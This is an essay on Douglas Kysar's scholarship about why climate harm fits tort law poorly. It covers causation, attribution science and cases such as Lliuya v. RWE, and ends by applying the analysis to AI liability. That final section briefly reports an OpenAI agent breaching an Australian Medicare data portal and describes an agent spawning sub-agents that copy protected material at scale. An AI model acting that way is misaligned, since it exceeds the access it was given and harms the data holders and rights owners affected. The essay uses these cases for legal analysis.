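# Douglas Kysar on Tort Law and Diffuse Climate Harm, and What It Implies for AI Liability

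## Why climate change does not fit tort law, and what Kysar concludes from it

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury for money or a court order. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. In the standard case, one person hurts another, as when A drives through a red light, hits B, and has to pay for B's broken leg. American judges developed most of the rules case by case, as common law, and the rules still assume a case like this.

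Climate change causes a different kind of injury, called diffuse harm, which many contributors produce together, which spreads over many victims, and in which no single link between contributor and victim is easy to prove. Greenhouse gases come from billions of cars, farms, boilers and power stations, mix in the atmosphere, and do damage decades later to people on other continents. Some of the harm that artificial intelligence does may also be diffuse, and lawyers have been arguing about climate harm for longer.

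Douglas Kysar, a professor at Yale Law School, has written about the mismatch for more than a decade. *What Climate Change Can Do About Tort Law* (Kysar, 2011) is about climate change, not AI, so any application to AI is an analogy. According to the abstract published by Lewis & Clark Law School, most scholars had asked what tort law could do about climate change and had answered, "Not much." Kysar agreed, and expected climate plaintiffs to lose on the substance of their claims. He then asked how climate suits might affect tort law, a question that had drawn far less attention.

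### Where the elements give way

Kysar calls climate change the "anti-tort". In the standard tort case, A wrongfully, directly and exclusively injures B, but climate change is so pervasive that it makes "both all of us and none of us responsible". He sees environmental economists and plaintiffs' lawyers as unlikely allies in resisting this description. The economists treat greenhouse gases as one more cost that polluters impose on other people, and would tax each additional ton by the amount of damage it causes. The lawyers treat the gases as one more pollution dispute. Kysar thinks both approaches are too narrow for the problem.

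A plaintiff who sues for negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and harm. Climate plaintiffs have often sued for public nuisance instead. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, and plaintiffs who claim one face most of the same difficulties, though the law uses different terms for them.

Duty is the legal obligation to take care toward the person who got hurt. Kysar treats it together with proximate cause, which limits liability for consequences too remote or unforeseeable to charge to the defendant. A driver can foresee the pedestrian at the crossing, but a power company that emits carbon dioxide has no closer relation to one person than to any other, including people not yet born. In a companion article, *Prods and Pleas*, Ewing and Kysar (2011) noted that any duty not to harm others through the climate could shrink drastically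 once judges required proximate causation, foreseeable harm and a workable division of damages.

Foreseeability may be the most likely of these to change. In *Applying Attribution*, Kysar and Soparkar (2023) observed that judges have been reluctant to hold individual defendants liable for natural catastrophes, but suggested that views of blame may change as hurricanes and wildfires become routine and climate science improves.

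Yet foreseeable harm does not guarantee a duty. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the plaintiff had fallen on a stairway during the New York City blackout of 1977. The power company, Consolidated Edison, had been grossly negligent, and falls in the dark were foreseeable. New York's highest court still shielded the company from liability, citing its own responsibility to "define an orbit of duty that places controllable limits on liability". The whole city had lost power, so allowing one claim would have implied allowing a great many others. An emitter of greenhouse gases can make the same argument about a much larger number of potential plaintiffs.

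Judges are sometimes willing to impose liability for a large loss. *Courting Disaster* (Weaver and Kysar 2017) describes a federal appeals court's 1964 decision about a flood on the Buffalo River, whose causes included the weather, careless seamanship and drunkenness on duty. The judges divided responsibility among the parties as if the case were an ordinary accident with several defendants. They reasoned that someone whose conduct carried a large risk of small damage should not be excused merely because the damage was larger, so long as it was of the same general sort. But that flood happened on one river, and the court could identify the parties who had contributed to it.

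Breach means falling short of reasonable care. Driving, heating a house and raising cattle are common and useful, and each adds very little to total emissions. Ewing and Kysar point out that these traits have protected activities from liability. They quote the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1881 that the public generally profits from individual activity, so it makes no sense for the actor to bear every hazard of it. To find a breach, a judge would have to decide what level of emissions was unreasonable, and from what date. Some defendants also hold permits. Under the law of Alabama and Tennessee, as one appeals court read it, an activity that regulators closely supervise and license cannot be a public nuisance.

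Under the usual test, but-for causation, a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This is an obstacle for climate plaintiffs because the sea would still rise without any one company's emissions. Nuisance law poses a similar obstacle, since a court will hold one of several contributors liable only if that person contributed substantially.

The last element is harm, which in a standard case has already happened to a particular person. Many of the worst effects of climate change are decades or centuries away, although current emissions affect whether they occur. In *Climate change and the future of tort law*, a lecture by a senior British judge, Sales (2025) suggested that the tendency to see climate change as a future risk may partly explain why England and Wales had no tort cases about it. Private plaintiffs in public nuisance must also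 show that their injury differs in kind from what the general public suffers.

Some climate plaintiffs nonetheless have their strongest case on harm. The residents of Kivalina, an Alaskan village exposed to storm surges as the sea ice melts, sued oil and power companies for the cost of moving. Their loss was local and they could put a figure on it, but they had trouble with the other elements of tort.

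### What a losing suit might change

In the second half of his article, Kysar goes back over the same elements in the same order and asks how climate suits might loosen them. He suggests that judges who have seen up close how countless small activities add up to a global problem may be readier to depart from the A-injures-B model in cases that have nothing to do with climate. Kysar speaks of a "bar for exoticism" in tort. Suits over toxic exposure, tobacco, the marketing of handguns, or reparations for slavery and the Holocaust have frustrated judges by their scale and policy consequences, but may look manageable next to climate change.

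He also hopes that judges will stop classifying cases as either private disputes or political questions. Legal scholars call a dispute polycentric when settling one point in it affects many others, and Kysar wants judges to treat polycentricity as a matter of degree.

Ewing and Kysar describe several existing doctrines that suggest what loosening each element could mean. On duty and proximate cause, they discuss a suit by descendants of enslaved Americans. A federal judge dismissed it as unsuited to courts because the dispute covered almost 400 years. They reply that the judge could have asked whether the harm was too remote, which is what duty and proximate cause are for. The plaintiffs might well have lost anyway, but later plaintiffs would have learned how remote is too remote.

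For breach, courts applying nuisance law can already use a test other than whether the defendant was careless. They may award damages if the harm is serious and the activity would remain feasible even if the defendant paid for that harm and similar harm to others. For causation, courts have devised market share liability, which divides damages among makers of an interchangeable product according to their sales. They have also devised presumptions that help asbestos victims when the biology of the disease is uncertain.

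Courts have also changed what counts as harm. Suppose a patient had less than an even chance of survival when a doctor negligently missed the diagnosis. She cannot prove that good care would probably have saved her, so under the ordinary test the doctor owes nothing. By 2008, the highest courts of at least twenty states had accepted that the lost chance itself can count as the injury.

These doctrines show that judges can relax the elements of a tort claim when a sympathetic class of victims would otherwise get nothing. But they all predate any decision on the merits of a climate suit, so they are weak evidence that climate suits would lead judges to relax the elements further.

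Kysar argues from history that railroad and workplace deaths in the later nineteenth century forced judges to recognize new kinds of risk, and that accidents with cars and consumer products in the twentieth made longer chains of responsibility visible. He thinks climate change should do the same in the twenty-first. The workplace example fits his argument poorly, though, because Ewing and Kysar cite industrial accidents as a prominent case of the tort system's inability to cope. Workers' compensation, a statutory scheme, later took those injuries largely out of tort. The crisis of uncompensated injuries did bring change, but much of it came from legislatures.

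Kysar thinks it matters whether tort law adapts because regulators depend on it. He calls tort the "backdrop and partner" of health, safety and environmental regulation. Agencies are slowly moving toward treating risks as parts of complicated systems that need constant monitoring and adjustment. He thinks tort law will have to "adapt or perish", because it will be no use to regulators as a partner if judges go on treating every harm as a collision between two isolated parties.

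Kysar's best evidence for the partnership is *Renken v. Harvey Aluminum*, a case he discusses in *The Public Life of Private Law* (2018). Fruit growers sued over fluoride fumes from an aluminium smelter, and in 1963 a federal court in Oregon ordered the company to install better pollution controls. The judge was settling a dispute between neighbors rather than setting air policy for Oregon, but his decision still led to cleaner air.

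Kysar suggests that later regulators may have owed some of their sophistication to private suits like *Renken*, in a passage quoted in the legal history blog post *Tort and environmental regulation* (2017). His view contrasts with the usual lesson about courts and pollution, which comes from *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*, a 1970 New York case in which the judges called themselves unequipped to make policy on air pollution.

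The case is good evidence that a private suit can do a regulator's work, but it offers little evidence about diffuse harm, because one smelter damaging nearby orchards is close to the A-injures-B pattern. Kysar also wonders in a footnote whether the growers would have got the same result if the company had not behaved so badly during the litigation.

### Why judges should hear claims they will reject

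None of this can happen if judges dismiss a case before reaching the elements of the tort, as they mostly did in the first climate suits. Trial judges dismissed all four of the major suits at least partly under the political question doctrine, which reserves some issues for Congress or the president. Defendants could also challenge standing, which requires a personal injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a court can remedy. Or they could argue preemption, meaning that a statute already governs the issue in place of tort law.

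Benjamin Ewing, then a recent Yale law graduate, and Kysar wrote *Prods and Pleas* against these exits. They begin by arguing that the founders divided power so that no branch could do too much, and that as a result sometimes no branch does enough. This was tolerable while the side effects of private activity stayed small, but they have now accumulated into threats such as climate change, and a government built to be slow has to deal with them.

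But divided power also lets one branch push another, through what Ewing and Kysar call prods and pleas. A prod makes further inaction uncomfortable. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), for example, the Supreme Court required the Environmental Protection Agency to give scientific reasons for failing to regulate greenhouse gases, which made delay very hard for the agency to defend. A plea is only a request, as when the justices wrote, more than once, that the mass of asbestos cases called for national legislation.

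On their account, a tort judgment can serve either purpose even when the plaintiff loses. A judge who rules for the defendant on the merits has to say which element failed and why, and this shows other officials what the common law leaves unprotected. They give the example of Cleveland's suit against investment banks over subprime mortgages. The judge found the claim preempted by state law but still addressed the merits, reviewed the rules on lending, and concluded that the federal government had expressly encouraged the loans. The city lost, but anyone who read the opinion could see where policy had gone wrong. A judge who holds that the dispute does not belong in court gives up the authority to make that kind of observation.

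Their strongest argument is probably a more technical one. When a judge refuses to review a treaty decision, another branch has already answered the question. But only courts can decide whether a plaintiff has a claim at common law. Congress may create a new right to sue, but it cannot rule that the plaintiff already had one. So a judge who dismisses the case, saying the matter belongs to the legislature, is really rejecting the claim without giving reasons.

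The results of a prod are unpredictable. California dropped its suit against carmakers once it had obtained stricter federal fuel and emissions standards. After suits against the gun industry, however, Congress gave manufacturers and dealers broad immunity in 2005. Ewing and Kysar accept this unpredictability and do not rest their case on good results. They say judges should hear tort claims because that is the job of a common law judge. Weaver and Kysar later put the point more strongly, writing that judges who avoid these claims on weak procedural grounds add to a sense that law has nothing to offer in a catastrophe.

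### The objections, and which of them survive

Kysar's article appeared again in August 2012, with three responses, in the Environmental Law Institute's *Environmental Law and Policy Annual Review*. The gentlest response was *A Comment on "What Climate Change Can Do About Tort Law"* by Ellen Peter, chief counsel of California's air pollution agency. Peter described Kysar as making lemonade from a "sack of doctrinal lemons", because judges would have to stretch precedent or get past it on every element of a tort claim.

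In *Comment on Doug Kysar's "What Climate Change Can Do About Tort Law"*, James Anderson, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, disputed Kysar's central claim, calling him "overly sanguine" about the ability of tort law to evolve in response to climate change or to suits about it. *Prods and Pleas* does not answer this criticism, and some of what Ewing and Kysar report there supports it. They say that most observers think judges have retreated from the expansion of liability that ran through much of the twentieth century. They also note that public nuisance claims over handguns, lead paint and subprime mortgages had widely failed. Handgun suits are among those that Kysar hopes will come to seem less exotic.

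When Kysar wrote, no judge had yet worked through a climate claim on the merits, so his mechanism was untested. Testing it might make one difficulty worse, because a reasoned defeat also sets a precedent. If a court carefully explains why an emitter owes no duty to distant victims, the next chemical company's lawyers will cite the opinion. *Strauss*, which narrowed duty, shows how judges may respond when the scale of a loss alarms them. The two articles are therefore in slight tension. A well-argued loss is enough for a plea to Congress, but Kysar's hope for tort doctrine depends on judges becoming more generous after hearing such cases.

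Anderson's other objection is that courts may not be competent to administer the kind of tort law Kysar wants. The Supreme Court had voiced a similar doubt in 2011, in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut*, noting that judges lack an agency's scientific, economic and technological resources. Ewing and Kysar have a good reply about judges' competence to hear a suit. They point out that when North Carolina sued over pollution drifting in from power plants in other states, the judge had only to find that the plants were spoiling the state's air and its chances of meeting existing air quality standards, not to invent new ones. But Anderson is worried about a later stage. If judges did relax the requirements of causation and harm for diffuse injuries, they would have to divide damages among many defendants and many more victims, case after case, and *Prods and Pleas* offers no plan for that.

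In the third response, David Buente, Quin Sorenson and Clayton Northouse objected that Kysar's program breaks the link between wrongdoer and harm, offends the separation of powers, and is unfair to the few whom plaintiffs choose to sue.

Ewing and Kysar's strongest argument is about the separation of powers. Congress or a state legislature can overturn a common law ruling with an ordinary statute, unlike a constitutional ruling, though Ewing and Kysar admit that the Senate's supermajority habits could get in the way. They hardly disagree with the critics about causation, which is a large part of why they expect most climate plaintiffs to lose on the merits. Their argument gets the question of causation before a judge but does not help plaintiffs prove it.

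Fairness is harder to settle. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe and two co-authors argued in 2010 that courts are the wrong place to address a global problem because they cannot bind all the relevant emitters. Ewing and Kysar raise a sharper form of this worry themselves, asking whether liability for something so widespread, on which people have come to depend, would upset expectations and single out defendants so arbitrarily as to conflict with the rule of law.

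Their first answer is that judges can deal with this inside tort law by ruling for the defendant, which works only for the cases that plaintiffs lose. For the cases that plaintiffs win, they say that common law judges have always adjusted rules after the event, that the rule of law includes a right to argue one's grievance as well as a right to clear rules, and that some uncertainty is the price "we all pay" for light regulation. But if a climate plaintiff won, the companies named in the complaint, of which there were five in *American Electric Power*, would pay first.

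## Tracing climate harm to a particular company

To make an oil company pay for a loss such as flood damage, a plaintiff must show that the company caused climate change and that climate change caused the loss (Dana 2024, *Corporate Liability for Climate Change Adaptation Costs*). Scientists have become much better at linking climate change to particular losses. Linking a single company to climate change is harder, mainly because of the test for causation that courts normally use.

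### Why a small share fails the but-for test

Benjamin and Seck explain in *Causation* that the but-for test in common law countries usually requires a plaintiff to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct.

Suppose a storm surge comes over a town's sea wall, and one company is responsible for 3% of all greenhouse gas emissions. Without that company's emissions the sea would be very slightly lower, but the town would still flood unless the water only just topped the wall. Every other emitter can say the same, so nobody is liable for a flood they caused together. Dana argues that better science will never solve this, because each share is small however precisely it is measured.

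The climate scientists Callahan and Mankin (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*. They run a climate model with and without one company's emissions, and treat the difference as damage that would not have happened but for the company.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the injury. No single company is a but-for cause of the flood, but each may be a but-for cause of some extra damage if its emissions made the water slightly deeper. A judge would have to accept that extra damage as an injury in its own right.

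### The substitutes courts already have

Courts dealt with harms caused by many small contributors long before climate change. In nuisance law, a polluter cannot escape liability for its own contribution by pointing to other polluters. Kysar and Soparkar read the rule as covering any contribution above a trivial minimum. Some courts ask whether the defendant was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which can be less demanding than it sounds. *Substantial Factor Causation in Climate Public Nuisance Suits*, an article in a student law journal, cites a ruling that a contribution need only be "more than negligible or theoretical". It is uncertain whether an oil company's share would be large enough. Dana cites an estimate that five of the largest producers together account for about 7.4% of cumulative emissions. The plaintiff must also prove the other elements of the nuisance claim.

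A court can also shift the burden of dividing the harm to the defendants. If the plaintiff proves that several wrongdoers combined to cause the harm, a defendant who wants to pay for only part of it must show how to separate that part from the rest. If nobody can separate the parts, each defendant may owe the full amount, which lawyers call joint and several liability. This would help a climate plaintiff greatly, but advances in source attribution make it less likely, because a company can more easily limit its liability to its own share when scientists can measure that share well.

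Market share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1980. Pregnant women had taken a drug called DES, and years later some of their daughters developed cancer. About two hundred companies had made DES, and by then the daughters usually could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let a daughter sue a group of makers that together held a "substantial share" of the market. *Alternative and Market-Share Liabilities (2006)* explains that the court later made clear that each maker owed damages only in proportion to its market share. A company with 10% of the market would pay $10,000 of a $100,000 loss.

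Market-share liability requires that the plaintiff be unable, through no fault of her own, to identify the product's maker, and that the product carry the same risk whoever made it. Few states have adopted the doctrine. Some courts have extended it to MTBE, a gasoline additive that is impossible to trace to a refinery once it reaches groundwater.

Dana thinks fossil fuels can meet the requirement of equal risk, because the warming from coal, oil and gas can be measured in a common unit. He also thinks they suit the doctrine better than DES did in one respect, because every large emitter contributed something to every climate harm, while many DES makers had nothing to do with a particular daughter's illness.

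That difference also weakens the analogy, though. *Sindell* solved the problem of a plaintiff who could not tell which company had made the pills. A climate plaintiff knows who the contributors are, but none of them contributed enough, so a judge who applied *Sindell* to emissions would be changing the doctrine's purpose.

Fairness is also a problem. The *Sindell* dissent objected that liability would fall on whichever makers Californians could sue. Similarly, climate plaintiffs have mostly sued American and European companies, leaving out state-owned producers such as Saudi Aramco and Gazprom. Dana would therefore make each company pay only for its own share of global emissions, even if the plaintiff then recovers only a small part of the loss.

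The loss-of-chance doctrine, which helps patients whose odds were already poor, deals with uncertainty about the injury. If a doctor's mistake cuts a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 25%, a court may award damages for the lost 15 percentage points. The patient must still prove that the mistake probably reduced the chance, and courts have mostly kept the doctrine to medical cases. A homeowner could try to argue by analogy that warming had reduced her chance of avoiding a flood, but any one company would have reduced it very little.

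### What attribution science can measure

Kysar and Soparkar distinguish several kinds of attribution. Source attribution estimates how much of climate change, or of a harm it causes, comes from a particular company, country or other actor. One study they cite traces nearly two-thirds of the carbon dioxide emitted since the 1750s to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement. This makes climate change look more like an ordinary pollution case, with dozens of defendants instead of billions. Impact attribution links warming to broad effects such as rising seas, shrinking glaciers and more frequent heatwaves. Event attribution estimates how much climate change raised the likelihood or severity of a particular event. Scientists can now produce these estimates within days.

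An event attribution study often reports a risk ratio, RR, which is how many times likelier the event became because of warming. A simple formula turns this into a probability of causation:

Probability of causation = 1 − 1/RR

Suppose a flood that used to come once a century now comes three times a century, a risk ratio (RR) of 3. One of the three would have come anyway and warming accounts for the other two, so the chance that warming caused any given flood is two-thirds. When RR is 2, the chance is 50%, so a plaintiff who has to show that warming more likely than not caused the flood needs an RR above 2.

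After severe floods in western Europe in the summer of 2021, scientists in the World Weather Attribution network estimated that warming had made the event between 1.2 and 9 times more likely. Under the formula, the probability that warming caused the floods is about 17% at the low end and 89% at the high end. A judge could not tell from that range whether warming probably caused them. The results for heatwaves are much clearer. By one estimate, warming made that summer's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest 150 times more likely, which gives a probability above 99%.

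Saad, in *Attribution for Climate Torts*, compares this kind of reasoning with epidemiology, which courts have admitted since the 1970s in suits over asbestos and other toxic products. The comparison is a good argument for admitting climate studies as evidence, but it helps less in identifying a defendant. If workers in one company's factory have three times the usual rate of a disease, the statistic points to that factory, whereas the risk ratio for a flood reflects all human emissions, including the plaintiff's.

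Linking the harm to one company also requires an estimate of that company's share of emissions. In a hypothetical case, a town loses $100 million in a flood, scientists attribute 60% of the flood's risk to warming (an RR of 2.5), and the defendant produced 3% of all emissions. Multiplying the three figures gives the defendant's share of the loss, $1.8 million.

The multiplication rests on some unstated legal choices. Under the usual all-or-nothing standard, a court would treat 60% as proof that warming caused the whole flood, and the company's 3% share would come to $3 million. If the RR were 1.9, the same court would award nothing. The calculation also assumes that a company's share of the damage equals its share of emissions. Callahan and Mankin warn that this may not hold, because the damage from a ton of emissions depends on when it was emitted and on the kind of harm.

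### Putting a figure on one producer

Callahan and Mankin try to replace this multiplication with a simulation. They start from public records of what each company produced. They then calculate global temperature with and without a given company's emissions, running a simplified climate model over a thousand times to allow for uncertainty about how the climate responds. Using results from larger climate models, they estimate how much the difference in global temperature changes the heat of the five hottest days of the year in each region. Finally, they use the past relationship between extreme heat and economic growth to estimate lost income.

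They estimate that Chevron's emissions account for about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020, and that extreme heat resulting from those emissions cost the world economy about $1.98 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. For all 111 companies in the study, the estimated loss is $28 trillion, with a range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion.

These figures are good evidence that each of the largest producers made the world poorer, but weaker evidence that a producer harmed any particular plaintiff. For example, estimates of Chevron's contribution to the economic effects of the 2010 Russian heatwave range from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. The range is wide because an average relationship between heat and growth is less reliable for one place in one year. The heaviest losses are in the tropics, while many plaintiffs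 are American cities and counties.

The calculation also covers only extreme heat. Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* notes that people in North Carolina who lost property to Hurricane Helene could not readily use it. A city suing over the cost of a sea wall would also need another method. Callahan and Mankin expect that researchers can adapt their method to other hazards.

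### Who answers for the fuel that customers burn

These totals include emissions from fuel that the companies sold and others burned. In their climate reports, companies call these Scope 3 emissions, and such emissions make up the vast majority of an oil company's total. If a court counted only the emissions from a producer's own wells and refineries, most of the liability would disappear.

No model can determine which count is right, because the ton of carbon dioxide is the same whether a court attributes it to the company that pumped the oil, the driver who burned it or the government that licensed the well. Attributing it in full to all three would count it three times. In 2021 a federal appeals court made this point against New York City, which had sued five oil companies, observing that "every single person who uses gas and electricity" contributes to global warming.

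Kysar and Soparkar describe two replies. Plaintiffs can try to prove that the companies knew about the danger and misled the public, which would make customers seem less responsible, as similar proof did for smokers in the tobacco litigation. Or they can point to Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up hazardous waste, which makes past owners, current owners and some transporters pay. The deception argument seems stronger to me in principle, but it depends on evidence that plaintiffs can usually get only if a case moves toward trial. Congress drew on tort principles when it wrote Superfund, but Superfund is still a statute, and a judge might reasonably wait for Congress to pass a similar one for climate change.

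If deception is the reason for holding producers liable, a court also has to decide when the deception began. Dana argues that only emissions from the period when a company acted wrongfully should count. The start date makes a large difference. For an emitter responsible for 5% of global emissions, Callahan and Mankin estimate $4.2 trillion in losses from heat if the count starts in 1850, $3.3 trillion if it starts in 1977, when ExxonMobil made its first reported successful projection of warming, and $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990.

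### What courts have done

American courts have hardly begun to use any of this. In 2011, the Supreme Court rejected the plaintiffs' federal common law claims in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* because the Clean Air Act had displaced the law they relied on. Kivalina's suit failed on appeal for the same reason in 2012. The trial judge had found the link between the companies and the village too weak even for standing, but no court had tried the question of causation on the evidence.

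Later plaintiffs turned to state law, and oil companies spent years trying to move the cases to federal court, where they expected more favorable rulings. Some state judges have let the claims proceed. A Hawaii judge who refused to dismiss Honolulu's suit called it unprecedented and added, "But it is still a tort case." According to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025), only a small fraction of climate suits worldwide had succeeded as of May 2025, and none of those had produced liability damages.

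The Supreme Court may decide whether the state suits can continue. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Suncor and ExxonMobil in 2018 for help with the costs of climate change. The Court took up *Suncor v. Boulder County* in February 2026 and heard argument on October 5. The Associated Press reported in *U.S. Supreme Court weighs local governments' climate change lawsuits* (2026) that key justices seemed wary of how far such litigation could spread but torn over the legal questions. Drugmand (2026) wrote in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that some justices also seemed skeptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments.

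The Court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Its decision could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed, as Kusnetz (2026) noted in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*. The justices are deciding whether local governments may bring these claims in state court at all, so even if Boulder wins, it will still have to prove causation.

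A German court went further in a case that Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, brought against the power company RWE in 2015. He said melting glaciers were filling a lake above his town, and that the lake might flood his house. His lawyers first put RWE's share of global industrial emissions at 0.47% and later at 0.38%, and he asked the company for roughly €17,000, the same share of the cost of protection. He relied on a rule of German property law that applies regardless of fault, as CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* explains, so he did not have to prove that RWE had been careless.

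The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim on May 28, 2025. Its experts estimated a 1% risk of a flood reaching the house over the next 30 years, which the judges thought too low to count as an imminent threat. Luciano Lliuya had asked the judges to multiply the risk by two to four to allow for further warming. The judges replied that the experts had already allowed for it, and that even the higher figure would be below 5%.

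The judges nevertheless accepted much of his legal argument, as Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains. They held that a large emitter can in principle owe a share of the cost of protecting property, even in another country. On the facts he pleaded, RWE's emissions met the German version of the but-for test. The court found RWE's 0.38% share substantial compared with those of other emitters, rejecting the company's argument that it was too small to matter. It also held that RWE could have known about the danger since the mid-1960s, and that the company's government permits did not oblige a neighbor to tolerate the harm.

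This is the best judicial support so far for liability in proportion to emissions, but the court was asking whether the claim would succeed if the facts were true, and it dismissed the case without finding that RWE's emissions had endangered the house. In *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025), RWE described the suit as a failed attempt to create a precedent. RWE also burned much of its fuel itself, so the ruling is less useful against an oil company whose customers burn most of its fuel.

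Kysar's prediction that climate plaintiffs would lose has held up so far, but mostly not for the reasons he gave. He expected them to fail on the elements of tort, but American judges have mostly stopped the cases before reaching those elements. In the German case, the court accepted the plaintiff's theory of causation as a matter of law, though causation had looked like the hardest element. He lost because he could not prove a sufficient threat of harm.

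Kysar's prediction that climate suits would change the rest of tort law has much less support. He expected the change to come from judges who had engaged closely with climate claims, and few American judges have had the chance. In 2023, he and Soparkar suggested that owners of coastal buildings might have to investigate the risk of rising seas to meet their duty of care to visitors, but they acknowledged that case law had "yet to develop" on the point. Their other examples include a suit accusing Exxon of failing to prepare a Massachusetts oil terminal for flooding. A judge declined to dismiss it, but it relied on the Clean Water Act. Even if similar claims succeed in tort, courts would be expecting people to prepare for a warmer climate, which is a much smaller change than relaxing the causation requirement in suits over handguns or toxic chemicals.

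## Which AI harms raise the same problems of causation

AI can cause harm in three broad ways. One system may injure a particular person or organization. A single model may contribute to a large disaster, such as by helping someone build a weapon. Harm may also build up from many systems and users, as it would if AI reduced the number of entry-level jobs or made fraud more common. Only this third kind of harm closely resembles climate change when judged by the elements of a tort claim.

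### Injuries by one system

Two American teenagers died by suicide in 2024 and 2025 after becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots, one on Character.AI and the other on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both had told the chatbots about their suicidal thoughts, as Carro and Lagnado (2026) recount in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, and their families sued the companies.

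Such cases are hard to win because a suicide rarely has a single cause, and courts have often treated it as the victim's own act, which can relieve anyone else of liability. But these difficulties are familiar in tort law. The victim was the company's own user, so a duty of care is at least plausible. A jury can compare the company's safeguards with what a careful company would have done, and the conversations may survive as evidence. The case still has an identifiable defendant and victim, even if the lawyers dispute how much the defendant contributed to the death.

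The same is true when the victim is an institution. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anyone suing over the breach would have to prove a loss but would already know whose system was responsible.

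In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that general-purpose law, including tort, can deal with AI without new statutes. "Fraud is still fraud," he writes. "Harm is still harm." His argument is fairly persuasive for injuries like these, but less so when nobody can tell who harmed whom.

### A disaster to which one model contributed

Suppose terrorists release a pathogen, and investigators find that an AI model helped them with the laboratory work. The number of victims might lead judges to limit the developer's duty, as New York's highest court did for the power company in *Strauss*. Otherwise, the claim would resemble one over an industrial accident more than one over climate change. It would involve one event, one group of attackers and possibly one developer, and the argument about breach would concern particular safeguards. Causation would depend on the single, difficult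 question of whether the attackers could have succeeded without the model.

### Harm from many systems at once

Economists have measured one possible diffuse harm, the loss of entry-level work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations where AI could affect the largest share of the work, and grew about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

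The 21 missing workers are a problem for a tort lawyer because nobody can identify them. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing the ones they had, so the people who lost out are mostly applicants who never got an offer. An applicant can't show that she was one of the 21, whereas a homeowner suing over a flood can at least show that her house flooded.

The cause of the shortfall is also in dispute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal, though they give good reasons to suspect AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, it remains when they leave out technology firms, and it appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. But some of the gap opened before ChatGPT was released, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. It also shrinks when the researchers account for education,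 which could mean that something else is hurting the job market for graduates, or that AI is hurting it because AI is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, called its diagnosis flawed.

Research from other countries only partly supports the American findings. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

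*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette, found that employment generally grew through December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. A later study by the agency found little evidence that AI explained the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Researchers at the Bank of Canada did find a growing risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations, mainly because jobs had become harder to find, but they measured the increase from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

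Economists have no model as trusted as climate scientists' physical models for estimating what the labor market would be like without AI, let alone without a particular developer's products.

Even perfect evidence of causation would probably not save the claim, because losing work to a competitor's technology is ordinarily not a legal wrong. English judges applied this principle in 1410, when they rejected a claim by two Gloucester schoolmasters against a rival who had drawn away their pupils and forced down their fees. Similarly, an applicant has no right to a job that an employer decides not to create, and a developer does not wrong her by selling that employer a useful product. Climate plaintiffs are better off in this respect because tort law has long recognized damage to a house as a harm.

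Mass fraud is therefore a closer parallel to climate change than lost jobs are. Suppose criminals use several companies' models to write millions of convincing messages. The victims have lost money through an obvious wrong, but they usually cannot tell which model wrote the message, and no developer has a closer relation to one recipient than to any other. The developers did not commit the fraud, so a plaintiff would have to show that they carelessly failed to refuse requests they could have recognized as fraudulent. Judges are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

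### Several firms, and a user in between

Several parties usually affect what an AI product does. One company trains the model, another may adapt it, a third may build it into a service, and the user decides what to ask for. Kim (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* that the main difficulty for tort law is this spread of control among many people, and that the supposed autonomy of AI systems is a distraction.

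AI agents can lengthen the chain of causation. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user made a lawful request, the developer supplied a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents because they have no legal personality.

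A handful of companies is still a manageable number of defendants, far fewer than the world's emitters. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) proposes treating an AI system somewhat like an employee and making everyone who controlled it jointly and severally liable.

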